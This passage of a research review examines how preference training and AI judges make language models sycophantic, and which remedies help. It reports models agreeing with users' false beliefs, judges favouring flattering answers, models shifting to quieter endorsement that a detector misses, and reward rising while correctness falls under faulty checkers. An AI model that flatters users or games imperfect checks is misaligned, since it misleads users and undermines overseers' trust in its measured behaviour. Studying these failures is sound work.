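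Preference training can also spread sycophancy without biased raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 became sycophantic during preference training, and that a teacher model, whose answers are used as training data, can pass on its tendency to agree through neutral pairs. Six other methods of training on preferred and rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy as the original method. Removing up to 60,000 examples that appeared responsible had little effect. Checking the labels for sycophantic choices would miss any sycophancy that spreads through neutral pairs.

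AI judges can also introduce a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for and selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model using scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising them produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Values chosen at random sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the result shows that badly chosen instructions can increase it but doesn't show that AI judges usually do.

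The same researchers found a larger effect that involved no training. When they placed a description of the user immediately before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality and views also increased it, even when that person was not the current user. Long passages of impersonal analysis slightly reduced it.

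## Changing who labels and how they judge

A developer can also try to reduce agreement bias while collecting the labels, by having more people judge each comparison, choosing different raters, or giving raters better evidence. To improve the trained model, a remedy has to reduce how often raters choose the false answer in mixed pairs, not just make the labels more consistent.

### More raters and majority votes

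Many projects collect several judgements on each comparison and keep the majority choice. The argument for this is based on Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result about groups choosing between two options. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) lists the theorem's classical conditions: every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and voters err independently. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

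The same arithmetic works in reverse when each voter is more likely to be wrong. Suppose five raters judge the ten-percent answer against the whole-brain answer without consulting one another, and each has a 60 percent chance of choosing the false one. The false answer wins if three, four or five of them choose it:

$$10 \times 0.6^3 \times 0.4^2 + 5 \times 0.6^4 \times 0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

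The majority is therefore wrong about 68 percent of the time, more often than a single rater. It would be wrong about 85 percent of the time with 25 raters and 98 percent with 101.

Real projects mix popular misconceptions with questions that most raters get right, which can hide the problem. In the invented example below, one question in five involves a misconception. Each rater has a 40 percent chance of being right on those questions and a 70 percent chance on the others.

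| Raters per question | Majority right on misconceptions | Majority right on other questions | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 64% |
| 5 | 32% | 84% | 73% |
| 25 | 15% | 98% | 82% |
| 101 | 2% | Almost 100% | 80% |

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would think 25 raters were a great improvement on one, although the labels on misconceptions had become much worse. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this result. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which something the voters have in common pushes their accuracy below one half. In the example, that share is 20 percent, and adding raters cannot remove it.

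High inter-rater agreement does not prove that labels are accurate, because the agreement rate depends on how lopsided the vote is, not on whether the majority is right. If 90 percent of raters choose the true answer, two raters picked at random will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The rate is the same if 90 percent choose the false answer.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority verdict of nine AI models was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent predicted if their errors had been independent. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about 9 percent of them, whereas independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a theoretical case in which judges' errors are more closely linked on bad answers than on good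 ones, so unanimous approval can be a sign of a shared error. The effect may differ in size among people, who may share fewer errors than AI models do, but a popular misconception can also lead many people to the same error.

### Filtering raters and auditing their working conditions

A developer can remove raters whose judgements seem unreliable instead of adding more. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared each person's ratings on pairs of similar prompts and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on about 37 percent of these pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request in different words.

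Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, so the filter shifted the verdicts towards the views of a particular group as well as reducing random noise.

It is unclear whether the new verdicts were better, because the prompts had no agreed harm score to compare them with. Some of the 13-point difference could come from the scale itself, since a person who scores nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it when recruiting.

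This kind of filter could make the labels worse when the question involves a misconception. Suppose that three of ten raters firmly believe the ten-percent claim, two know it is false, and five are unsure and choose the true answer 60 percent of the time. On average, the ten raters split evenly. If the filter removes the five unsure raters because their answers vary, three of the remaining five will choose the false answer.

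Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained stress, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm all day, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. If stress affected 20 percent of labels and made raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose such replies, the overall share of labels favoring them would rise by 3 percentage points. Hiring more people to work in the same conditions would not reduce that shift.

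Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an illustrative example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, because 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, and the evidence that annotation work is stressful comes mostly from content moderation, not from comparing AI answers.

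The proposed audit checks whether preferences drift during a work session, after many distressing prompts, or among many raters at once when their guidelines change. Labels that stayed stable after allowing for the topic, the model version and the guidelines would count against the hypothesis. The audit might detect agreement bias that grows as raters read hundreds of agreeable answers. It would miss a rater who has believed the ten-percent claim since school, because that rater's labels would not drift.

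### Separating the writer from the rater

The author-coupling conjecture of Shapira and colleagues suggests that having someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answers would be a more direct remedy. An independent rater will share the writer's misconception only as often as it occurs among the people the developer recruits.

How much this helps depends on how common the mistake is. Suppose people who believe a false claim choose the answer endorsing it 80 percent of the time, and everyone else chooses it 20 percent of the time.

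| Who judges the mixed pair | Share who believe the claim | Share of choices that go to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The person who wrote the prompt | 100% | 80% |
| Independent raters, unusual mistake | 10% | 26% |
| Independent raters, common mistake | 50% | 50% |
| Independent raters, very common mistake | 70% | 62% |

Separating the two roles would correct most labels when the user's mistake is unusual, such as misreading a contract. When the mistake is very common, the false answer would still win most comparisons.

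The conjecture also assumes that self-agreement accounts for much of the bias. If raters choose answers that agree with the user mainly to be kind, an independent rater might do the same, though perhaps less often than someone judging a correction of their own mistake. Independent raters also have to guess what the user wanted, and the user is usually the better judge on questions of taste or personal circumstances.

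Shapira and colleagues do not test the conjecture, and existing data sets differ in too many other ways to settle it. Researchers could test it directly by showing the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, then training a separate reward model on each group's labels. Asking everyone beforehand whether they believed the claim in each prompt would show whether self-agreement explained any difference between the models.

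Experts would help if they were less likely to hold the misconception. One neurologist who is right about the brain 80 percent of the time would label the ten-percent claim more accurately than any number of raters who are each right 40 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five such neurologists would be right about 94 percent of the time. But expertise only helps on the subjects it covers, and Koehler's study of scientists found that training does not stop people from favouring evidence for their own side. If a profession is divided on a question and a developer recruits raters from only one school of thought, the labels will reflect that school's view.

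### Approval from people who usually disagree

Another option is to keep the same raters but count their approval differently. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, lets users write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A simple majority vote would favour whichever political side had more raters, so the algorithm scores a note higher when people who have disagreed in their past ratings both find it helpful. It estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and in practice this estimate closely follows political leaning.

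Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters and at both political extremes. Raters were also more likely to say that the AI notes cited good sources. Independent ratings of the cited websites supported this, but covered only 58 percent of the AI writer's links and 38 percent of the human writers' links.

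The study shows that notes can appeal to people with different politics, but it did not test whether cross-group scoring selects more accurate notes than a majority vote would. The algorithm measures approval, and approval from both sides is good evidence of accuracy only if the two sides tend to make different mistakes. If 60 percent of left-leaning raters and 60 percent of right-leaning raters believe the ten-percent claim, an answer that repeats it will appear to have support from both sides. Conversely, a correct answer about vaccines would score poorly if one side rejected it, however strong its evidence.

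Cross-group scoring also needs a lot of ratings. The algorithm lowers the scores of notes that few people have rated. The AI notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. Although individual raters tended to like the AI notes more, 13 percent of them reached the threshold for publication, against 18 percent of the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. A labelling project that collects three to five judgements per comparison would have far too few for this method, unless it could estimate each rater's viewpoint from earlier work and combine ratings across many similar answers.

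### Arguments for both answers

The remaining remedies give raters more information to judge with. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on whether people can tell when an AI system is wrong about a difficult subject. The questions covered medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could rely on what they already knew.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. For each question, they gave an initial answer, discussed it with an AI model and then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. This is a more demanding version of asking people to consider the opposite.

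The arguments made people defer less to the model. On average, someone who started out undecided would have ended up about 83 percent sure of the model's answer without the arguments and about 74 percent sure with them. But the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73 percent with them and 69 percent without. Accepting the model's answer every time would have been slightly more accurate, at 75 percent.

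When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not. This is the result that matters most for mixed pairs, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of one question per person, or 192 answers in total. The two groups together got only 72 of these right. In 20 of those 72 cases, participants had no mistake to detect, because the model supported the correct answer throughout the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it before the experiment.

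### Online research

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each one, they stated their initial confidence, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, stated their confidence again, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 percent of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they might look into.

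The list did not help. Accuracy was 73 percent with it and 74 percent without it. More worryingly, the research itself made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. Raters could likewise become more confident in an answer to the brain question if it gave several real facts about neurons before repeating the ten-percent claim.

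After searching, people moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, and on average they gave the correct answer a higher probability than before. But GPT-4 was usually right, so growing more confident in it would improve the average even if people were poor at finding its mistakes. In a set of mixed pairs, where the user is always wrong, the same habit would do more harm.

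Participants also got this belief from the AI model rather than from their own past. That makes it easier to study, like the beliefs Koehler created about fictitious issues, but a belief formed by reading one answer may be easier to give up than one held for years. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and did equally well on average, at 73 percent. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50 and 58 percent. Ten people are too few to be sure, but these results suggest that finding good researchers may matter more than giving everyone the same instructions.

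The study is a weak test of expertise. Medical or legal experience did not significantly predict accuracy across all 48 questions combined, but a nurse might have done better than other raters on surgery and no better on contract law and Lojban.

### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers often compare this with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer. The adviser's answer is wrong about half the time.

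Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds of discussion with either two AI systems debating each other or a single AI adviser. The systems could cite scientific sources. Accuracy in the 448 debate sessions and 448 adviser sessions was as follows:

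| Participants | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In their summary, Rahman and colleagues report improvements of 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics. These figures are the differences between the final scores for debate and for the single adviser. Debate itself raised scores by about 7 points in both groups. The mainstream figure is larger mainly because the single adviser made those participants less accurate. The 4.7-point difference among sceptics was not statistically significant.

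The size of debate's advantage also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. According to the published breakdown, participants were right in about 84 percent of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and about 37 percent when it argued for the falsehood. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right three-quarters of the time, as GPT-4 was in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, they would be right about 72 percent of the time, slightly more often than after a debate. Debate is more useful when a developer has little reason to trust the adviser, as on questions where training may already have made the model sycophantic.

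Debate corrected firm beliefs less often. Among people who started with the wrong answer, 62 percent of those with low confidence switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 33 percent of those with high confidence. The experiment grouped people by their general view of COVID-19 rather than by whether they believed each claim. Before the debates, sceptics were almost as accurate as everyone else, so their scepticism evidently did not determine most of their answers. Each participant completed several sessions, so the 448 debates provide less evidence than debates with 448 different people would.

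### Debate after measuring beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured beliefs more directly. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics, and recorded what participants believed about a topic before showing them anything. People who hold the false general belief that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for example, are more likely to accept that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. Roughly half the participants in each condition held such a false belief. The five experiments included 507 people, each of whom read only one debate or talked to only one adviser.

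Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is consistent with 38 of 92 people being right beforehand and 53 afterwards. A single adviser made no significant difference, with accuracy going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent in a group of apparently 80 people.

The 16-point gain is the best evidence so far that arguments can move people away from a measured false belief, but it probably overstates the effect. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of the improvement may be a return towards chance. The two groups finished about 9 points apart, but with groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference would be roughly −6 to 24 points. The topics were deliberately unfamiliar, so many of the false beliefs may have been guesses that people could easily give up. No outside experts checked the statements.

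Voting helped once people had seen a debate. When Carro and colleagues combined participants' judgements into group decisions, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it, or from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when more confident people's votes counted for more. The jury theorem predicts this. A majority of three independent people would be right about 37 percent of the time if each person were right 41.3 percent of the time, and about 61 percent of the time if each were right 57.6 percent of the time. Discussion among the participants after the debate did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62 percent.

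After a debate, people were also more likely to be right when they were confident. Keeping only the judgements they made with at least 85 percent confidence raised accuracy from 61 to 75 percent, but meant discarding almost three-quarters of the judgements.

AI raters benefited less reliably from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief, it was right 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it. The model may have been following the instruction more than reasoning from the belief, so this result is weak evidence of how people with false beliefs respond.

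None of these debate experiments collected preference labels. Their participants began with a bare claim or heard from only one adviser, whereas raters who compare a mixed pair already see a case for each side. For these raters, debate would add replies in which each system can point out the other's errors. The replies could help most when the false answer relies on invented evidence, such as a brain scan that never took place. Reading them would also take time. Rahman and colleagues' sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and at that rate, judging each of the 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* once would take about 7,400 hours.

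## Correcting the reward after the labels are collected

A developer who already has biased labels can still change the reward before training a model on it. The simplest change is to subtract points from answers that agree with the user. A developer can also remove the reward model's internal signal for agreement, score answers against written criteria, or use AI judges and automatic checks instead of human raters. With all of these methods, it is hard to discourage wrong agreement without also discouraging agreement with users who are right.

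### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. As before, *A* is 1 for an endorsing answer and 0 for a correcting one. On prompts where the user's view is false, the corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corr}} = r - \lambda A$$

On all other prompts, the reward stays the same. The coefficient for each prompt is

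$$\lambda^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here β is the optimisation strength, *m*₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's endorsing answers, and *m*₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀, training would not increase endorsement, so the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example where 60 percent of raters prefer the endorsing answer in every mixed pair, endorsing answers lead by 0.41, so the penalty needed is 0.41 at any optimisation strength. With this penalty, endorsement stays at its starting rate of 30 percent instead of rising to 76 percent at strength 5. In the example where one endorsing answer insults the user, the penalty needed is zero under very weak optimisation, about 0.10 at strength 1 and 0.18 at strength 5. A penalty that is large enough for light training may therefore be too small for heavier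 training.

The penalty subtracts the same amount of reward from every endorsing answer to a prompt, so the model still learns from the labels which endorsements and which corrections are clearer or better written. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that endorse no more often than the starting model, the resulting model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty does not make the model more truthful than it was at the start, so in the first example the model would still endorse the ten-percent claim 30 percent of the time.

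Calculating a separate coefficient for every prompt would be impractical, so they also propose one shared penalty, which limits endorsement only on average. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer endorsement on half the prompts and 40 percent do on the other half, and the model initially endorses the false view 30 percent of the time on both halves. At strength 1, ordinary training would change these rates to 39 and 22 percent. The average would be just above 30 percent, so a shared penalty of about 0.03 would bring it back to 30, but the model would still endorse the false view about 38 percent of the time on the first half.

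### Deciding which views are false

Shapira and colleagues apply the penalty only when the user's view is false, because it is good to agree with a user who is right. Suppose a user correctly says that people use the whole brain, the starting model agrees 70 percent of the time, and 90 percent of raters prefer agreement. Ordinary training at strength 1 would raise agreement to about 95 percent. A rule against any increase in agreement would keep it at 70 percent.

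Someone therefore has to decide which prompts contain a false view. If the original raters decide, those who believe the ten-percent claim will mark it as true, and the penalty will not apply where it is needed. One verdict on a claim covers every answer to it, so a developer might be able to afford expert review of each claim but not of each comparison. Another option is to apply the penalty only to well-known misconceptions and hope that the model also becomes less sycophantic on other subjects.

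The developer also has to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a view by omission. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make errors that training can exploit. They did not test the penalty experimentally.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar idea in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a reward model's internal activity as input, on about 400 examples labelled as sycophantic or not. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. In the main test, a language model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems after the user said they liked or disliked it. When the comment with the highest original reward was chosen, having more candidates made the tone depend more on the user's opinion. With the penalty, the tone depended less on the user's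 opinion.

This probe also needed training examples with known answers. When Papadatos and Freedman trained it only on opinion questions, it learned to penalise all agreement. They then added film reviews that were clearly positive or negative, and counted an answer as sycophantic only when both the user and the assistant misjudged the review. The test was fairly easy for the probe, because some of its training examples were comments on poems that a user liked or disliked. Since a poem has no correct verdict, the result shows that the tone became steadier but doesn't show whether the comments became more accurate.

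### Removing an agreement direction

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the signal for agreement from inside the reward model. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, or vector, before turning it into a score. The researchers averaged the vectors of answers that agreed with a user's suggestion and of answers that did not. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *p*, with length 1. They then removed the part of each vector *h* that lies along this direction:

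$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The model then computes its score from the new vector, so it needs no retraining. The table gives simple averages of the published results on four sets of questions. The middle column covers questions the reward model got right without a suggestion, and the last column covers questions it got wrong.

| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer, before and after | Favoured the user's correct answer, before and after |
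|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

Wrong agreement fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. It rose in the other three, most sharply for AllenAI-Llama-8B on school mathematics, from 75.6 to 88.7 percent. For every model, helpful agreement fell more on average than wrong agreement did.

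The direction captures agreement whether or not the user is right, which explains much of this drawback. Fein and colleagues also tested how well a linear classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. Its scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Papadatos and Freedman's probe had reached 94 percent accuracy, but most of its training examples contrasted agreement with disagreement or neutrality, which is an easier distinction.

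The same method worked much better on the reward models' penalty for sounding uncertain. After the researchers removed the direction for uncertainty, an expression of doubt in the correct answer never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 2 points, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 percent. This could help an answer that corrects the ten-percent claim but describes some details as unsettled.

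A developer can also try to stop the reward model from learning to favour agreement. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports reducing a reward model's reliance on a sycophantic phrase planted in part of a preference data set. A planted phrase is a much clearer target than ordinary agreement, since an answer can endorse the ten-percent claim without any flattery.

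### Using the model's own answer as a baseline

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, avoided having to judge each claim by comparing a model's answers with and without pressure from the user. For each question, they prepared two passages of evidence supporting opposite conclusions and recorded the model's response to each. They then added a message in which someone claiming authority asserted one of the conclusions. They rewarded the model more for keeping its answer when only the pressure changed, and for changing its answer when the evidence changed.

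This reduced the models' tendency to follow a suggested answer by up to 17 points in a separate test with kinds of pressure that had not appeared in training. The reward also penalises hedging and agreeing with the asserted opinion, even when the evidence supports that opinion. Other parts of the reward favour following the evidence, so the net effect depends on how the developer weights them.

The baseline is only what the model would have said anyway. If biased labels have already taught a model the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, it will earn reward for repeating the myth, whatever the user thinks. The method can therefore reduce a model's deference to users without correcting errors the model learned from raters.

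### Rewards built from written criteria

An ordinary reward model gives a single score with no explanation. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) instead built a reward from separate criteria. They used an AI model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them. Three open models each scored candidate answers on these criteria and ranked the same answers using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then found the weights that best predicted each model's rankings and used the weighted sum of the scores as the reward.

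The grader scored sycophancy by comparing an answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. It counted a change in substance as sycophancy, so scoring did not require knowing which answer was true.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but sycophancy had a positive weight when the weights were fitted to rankings by one model, Gemma. When answers scored equally on the other criteria, the more sycophantic one tended to rank higher. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Because the weights were visible, the researchers could correct them. They also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not have positive weights.

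In the main test, models rated the same text from 1 to 5 twice, once after a user said they liked it and once after a user said they disliked it. A larger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The penalty also worked on written arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Results were similar for the version that constrained the weights. Some difference remained, partly because graders occasionally missed sycophancy. The researchers trained each model on the highest-scoring answers from a fixed set, so they did not test whether a model could learn to exploit the graders' mistakes under stronger optimisation.

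Fixed criteria may also limit what a reward can learn from biased labels. When Gaebler and colleagues altered labels to favour gender stereotypes in job recommendations, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained model, while criteria-based rewards passed on very little. Similarly, general criteria have no obvious way to encode a false belief about the brain. But if human raters often chose false answers, fitting the weights to their labels could still reduce the weight on accuracy. The accuracy score would also depend on which claims the AI grader rated as true.

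### Whether AI judges avoid the problem

Gemma's positive weight shows that an AI judge can favour sycophancy even when its instructions discourage it. Instructions can also create this preference by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran an experiment with values selected for their link to sycophancy. An AI model wrote the scoring instructions from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, but those for social harmony included "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

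Emphasising these values led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them, and the gap grew from 0.34 points after ten training steps to 2.95 points after 1,000. Compared with neutral instructions, emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points and suppressing them lowered it by about 1.

AI judges can also favour answers that match their own beliefs. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told judges to mark answers only by whether they matched a supplied reference answer, then replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. GPT-4o's marking accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent with random replacements and from 99.1 to 77.1 percent with plausible ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 2.3 and 1.3 points, respectively. Detailed instructions and requests to reason step by step did not solve the problem, much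 as asking raters to judge accuracy does not correct their false beliefs.

The judges in this test were usually favoring a correct answer over a false reference, which is less worrying than rejecting a correct reference. When a judge had answered a question wrongly itself, it marked about as accurately with the correct reference as with one that matched its mistake. But some of those mistakes may have been guesses, which are easier to set aside than a firm belief.

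Papadatos and Freedman found that selecting answers with Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI preferences, made comments on poems less sycophantic even without a penalty. They suggest that the lack of direct human bias may explain this, or that the model was too small to learn to favour sycophancy. The AI that supplied the preferences was itself somewhat sycophantic.

Replacing raters with AI judges should help on questions that the judge can answer correctly but many people can't. A capable model can probably identify the ten-percent claim as false. But as with human raters, adding more judges will not remove an error they all share.

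### When one bias replaces another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe a problem that can affect any of these corrections. If a reward favours several undesirable features and a developer penalises only one, training may push the model further towards the others. They call this reward bias substitution.

They tested it by penalising long answers while training a small Llama model with reinforcement learning. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training with the same reward but no penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change,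 so a test limited to those would not have shown the loss of accuracy.

The penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in to users, so the experiment does not show that correcting another bias causes sycophancy. However, among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour endorsement, and a penalty on endorsement could make answers longer.

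An imperfect agreement detector could also replace obvious sycophancy with a subtler kind. Suppose a model openly endorses the ten-percent claim in 20 percent of its answers, quietly accepts it in 10 percent by offering exercises for the unused brain, and corrects it in 70 percent. As before, both kinds of endorsement have a reward 0.41 higher than the corrections. The developer subtracts 0.41 from the answers the detector flags, but it flags only open endorsement.

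| Kind of answer | Before training | After training at strength 5, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Open endorsement | 20% | 12% |
| Quiet endorsement | 10% | 46% |
| Correction | 70% | 42% |

Endorsement has risen from 30 to 58 percent, although the rate measured by the detector has fallen from 20 to 12 percent. The true rate is better than the 76 percent expected with no penalty, but much worse than the developer would think.

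Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The effect of a correction also depends on what the starting model tends to write, which the collection may not show. They recommend training a model with the corrected reward, or using the reward to select its answers, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy together. None of the 30 published works they reviewed reported enough of these measurements to show that a correction had removed one bias without increasing others.

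### Rewards from answers that can be checked

For some tasks, a developer can reward correct answers without asking anyone which answer they prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, games and factual questions with answers in a database. A program can check a proof or run tests on code, and the result does not depend on what a rater believes.

The check still has to measure correctness, because a wrong program can pass weak tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that a model's reward can rise while its correctness falls if the checker accepts some wrong answers. In general, the information available during this kind of training is not enough to reveal such errors. The paper's remedy is to check some answers separately and use the results to adjust the training. In its experiments, this reduced the number of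 wrong answers the checker accepted and increased the number of correct answers.

Rewarding correct final answers can also encourage guessing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models trained this way often attempt far more questions instead of declining, and remain confident when they are wrong. A developer could reduce the incentive to guess by giving an honest "I don't know" more reward than a wrong answer.

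Training on checkable tasks does not necessarily reduce sycophancy elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a training stage that used rewards from such tasks. Papadatos and Freedman describe earlier work in which training on answers that ignored the user's opinion reduced sycophancy on survey questions about language technology, but not on questions about philosophy or politics. Gaebler and colleagues' results carried over from poems and mathematics to arguments, so whether results carry over may depend on the training method and on how similar the tasks are.

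A developer could use checkable questions more directly by adding a user's opinion that is right in some prompts and wrong in others. Rewarding the correct answer each time would not teach the model to agree or disagree automatically. The ten-percent claim could be one of these questions, since a reference work can settle it. However, a full answer about how to learn better contains advice and emphasis as well as facts, and a judge would still have to assess the advice and emphasis.

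Many requests have no reference answer. The tenant who planned fake reviews because of the black mould needs sympathy, practical help and a warning against posting them. A database could help with the health risks of mould or the law on false reviews, but not with deciding how firmly to challenge someone who is angry for a good reason.
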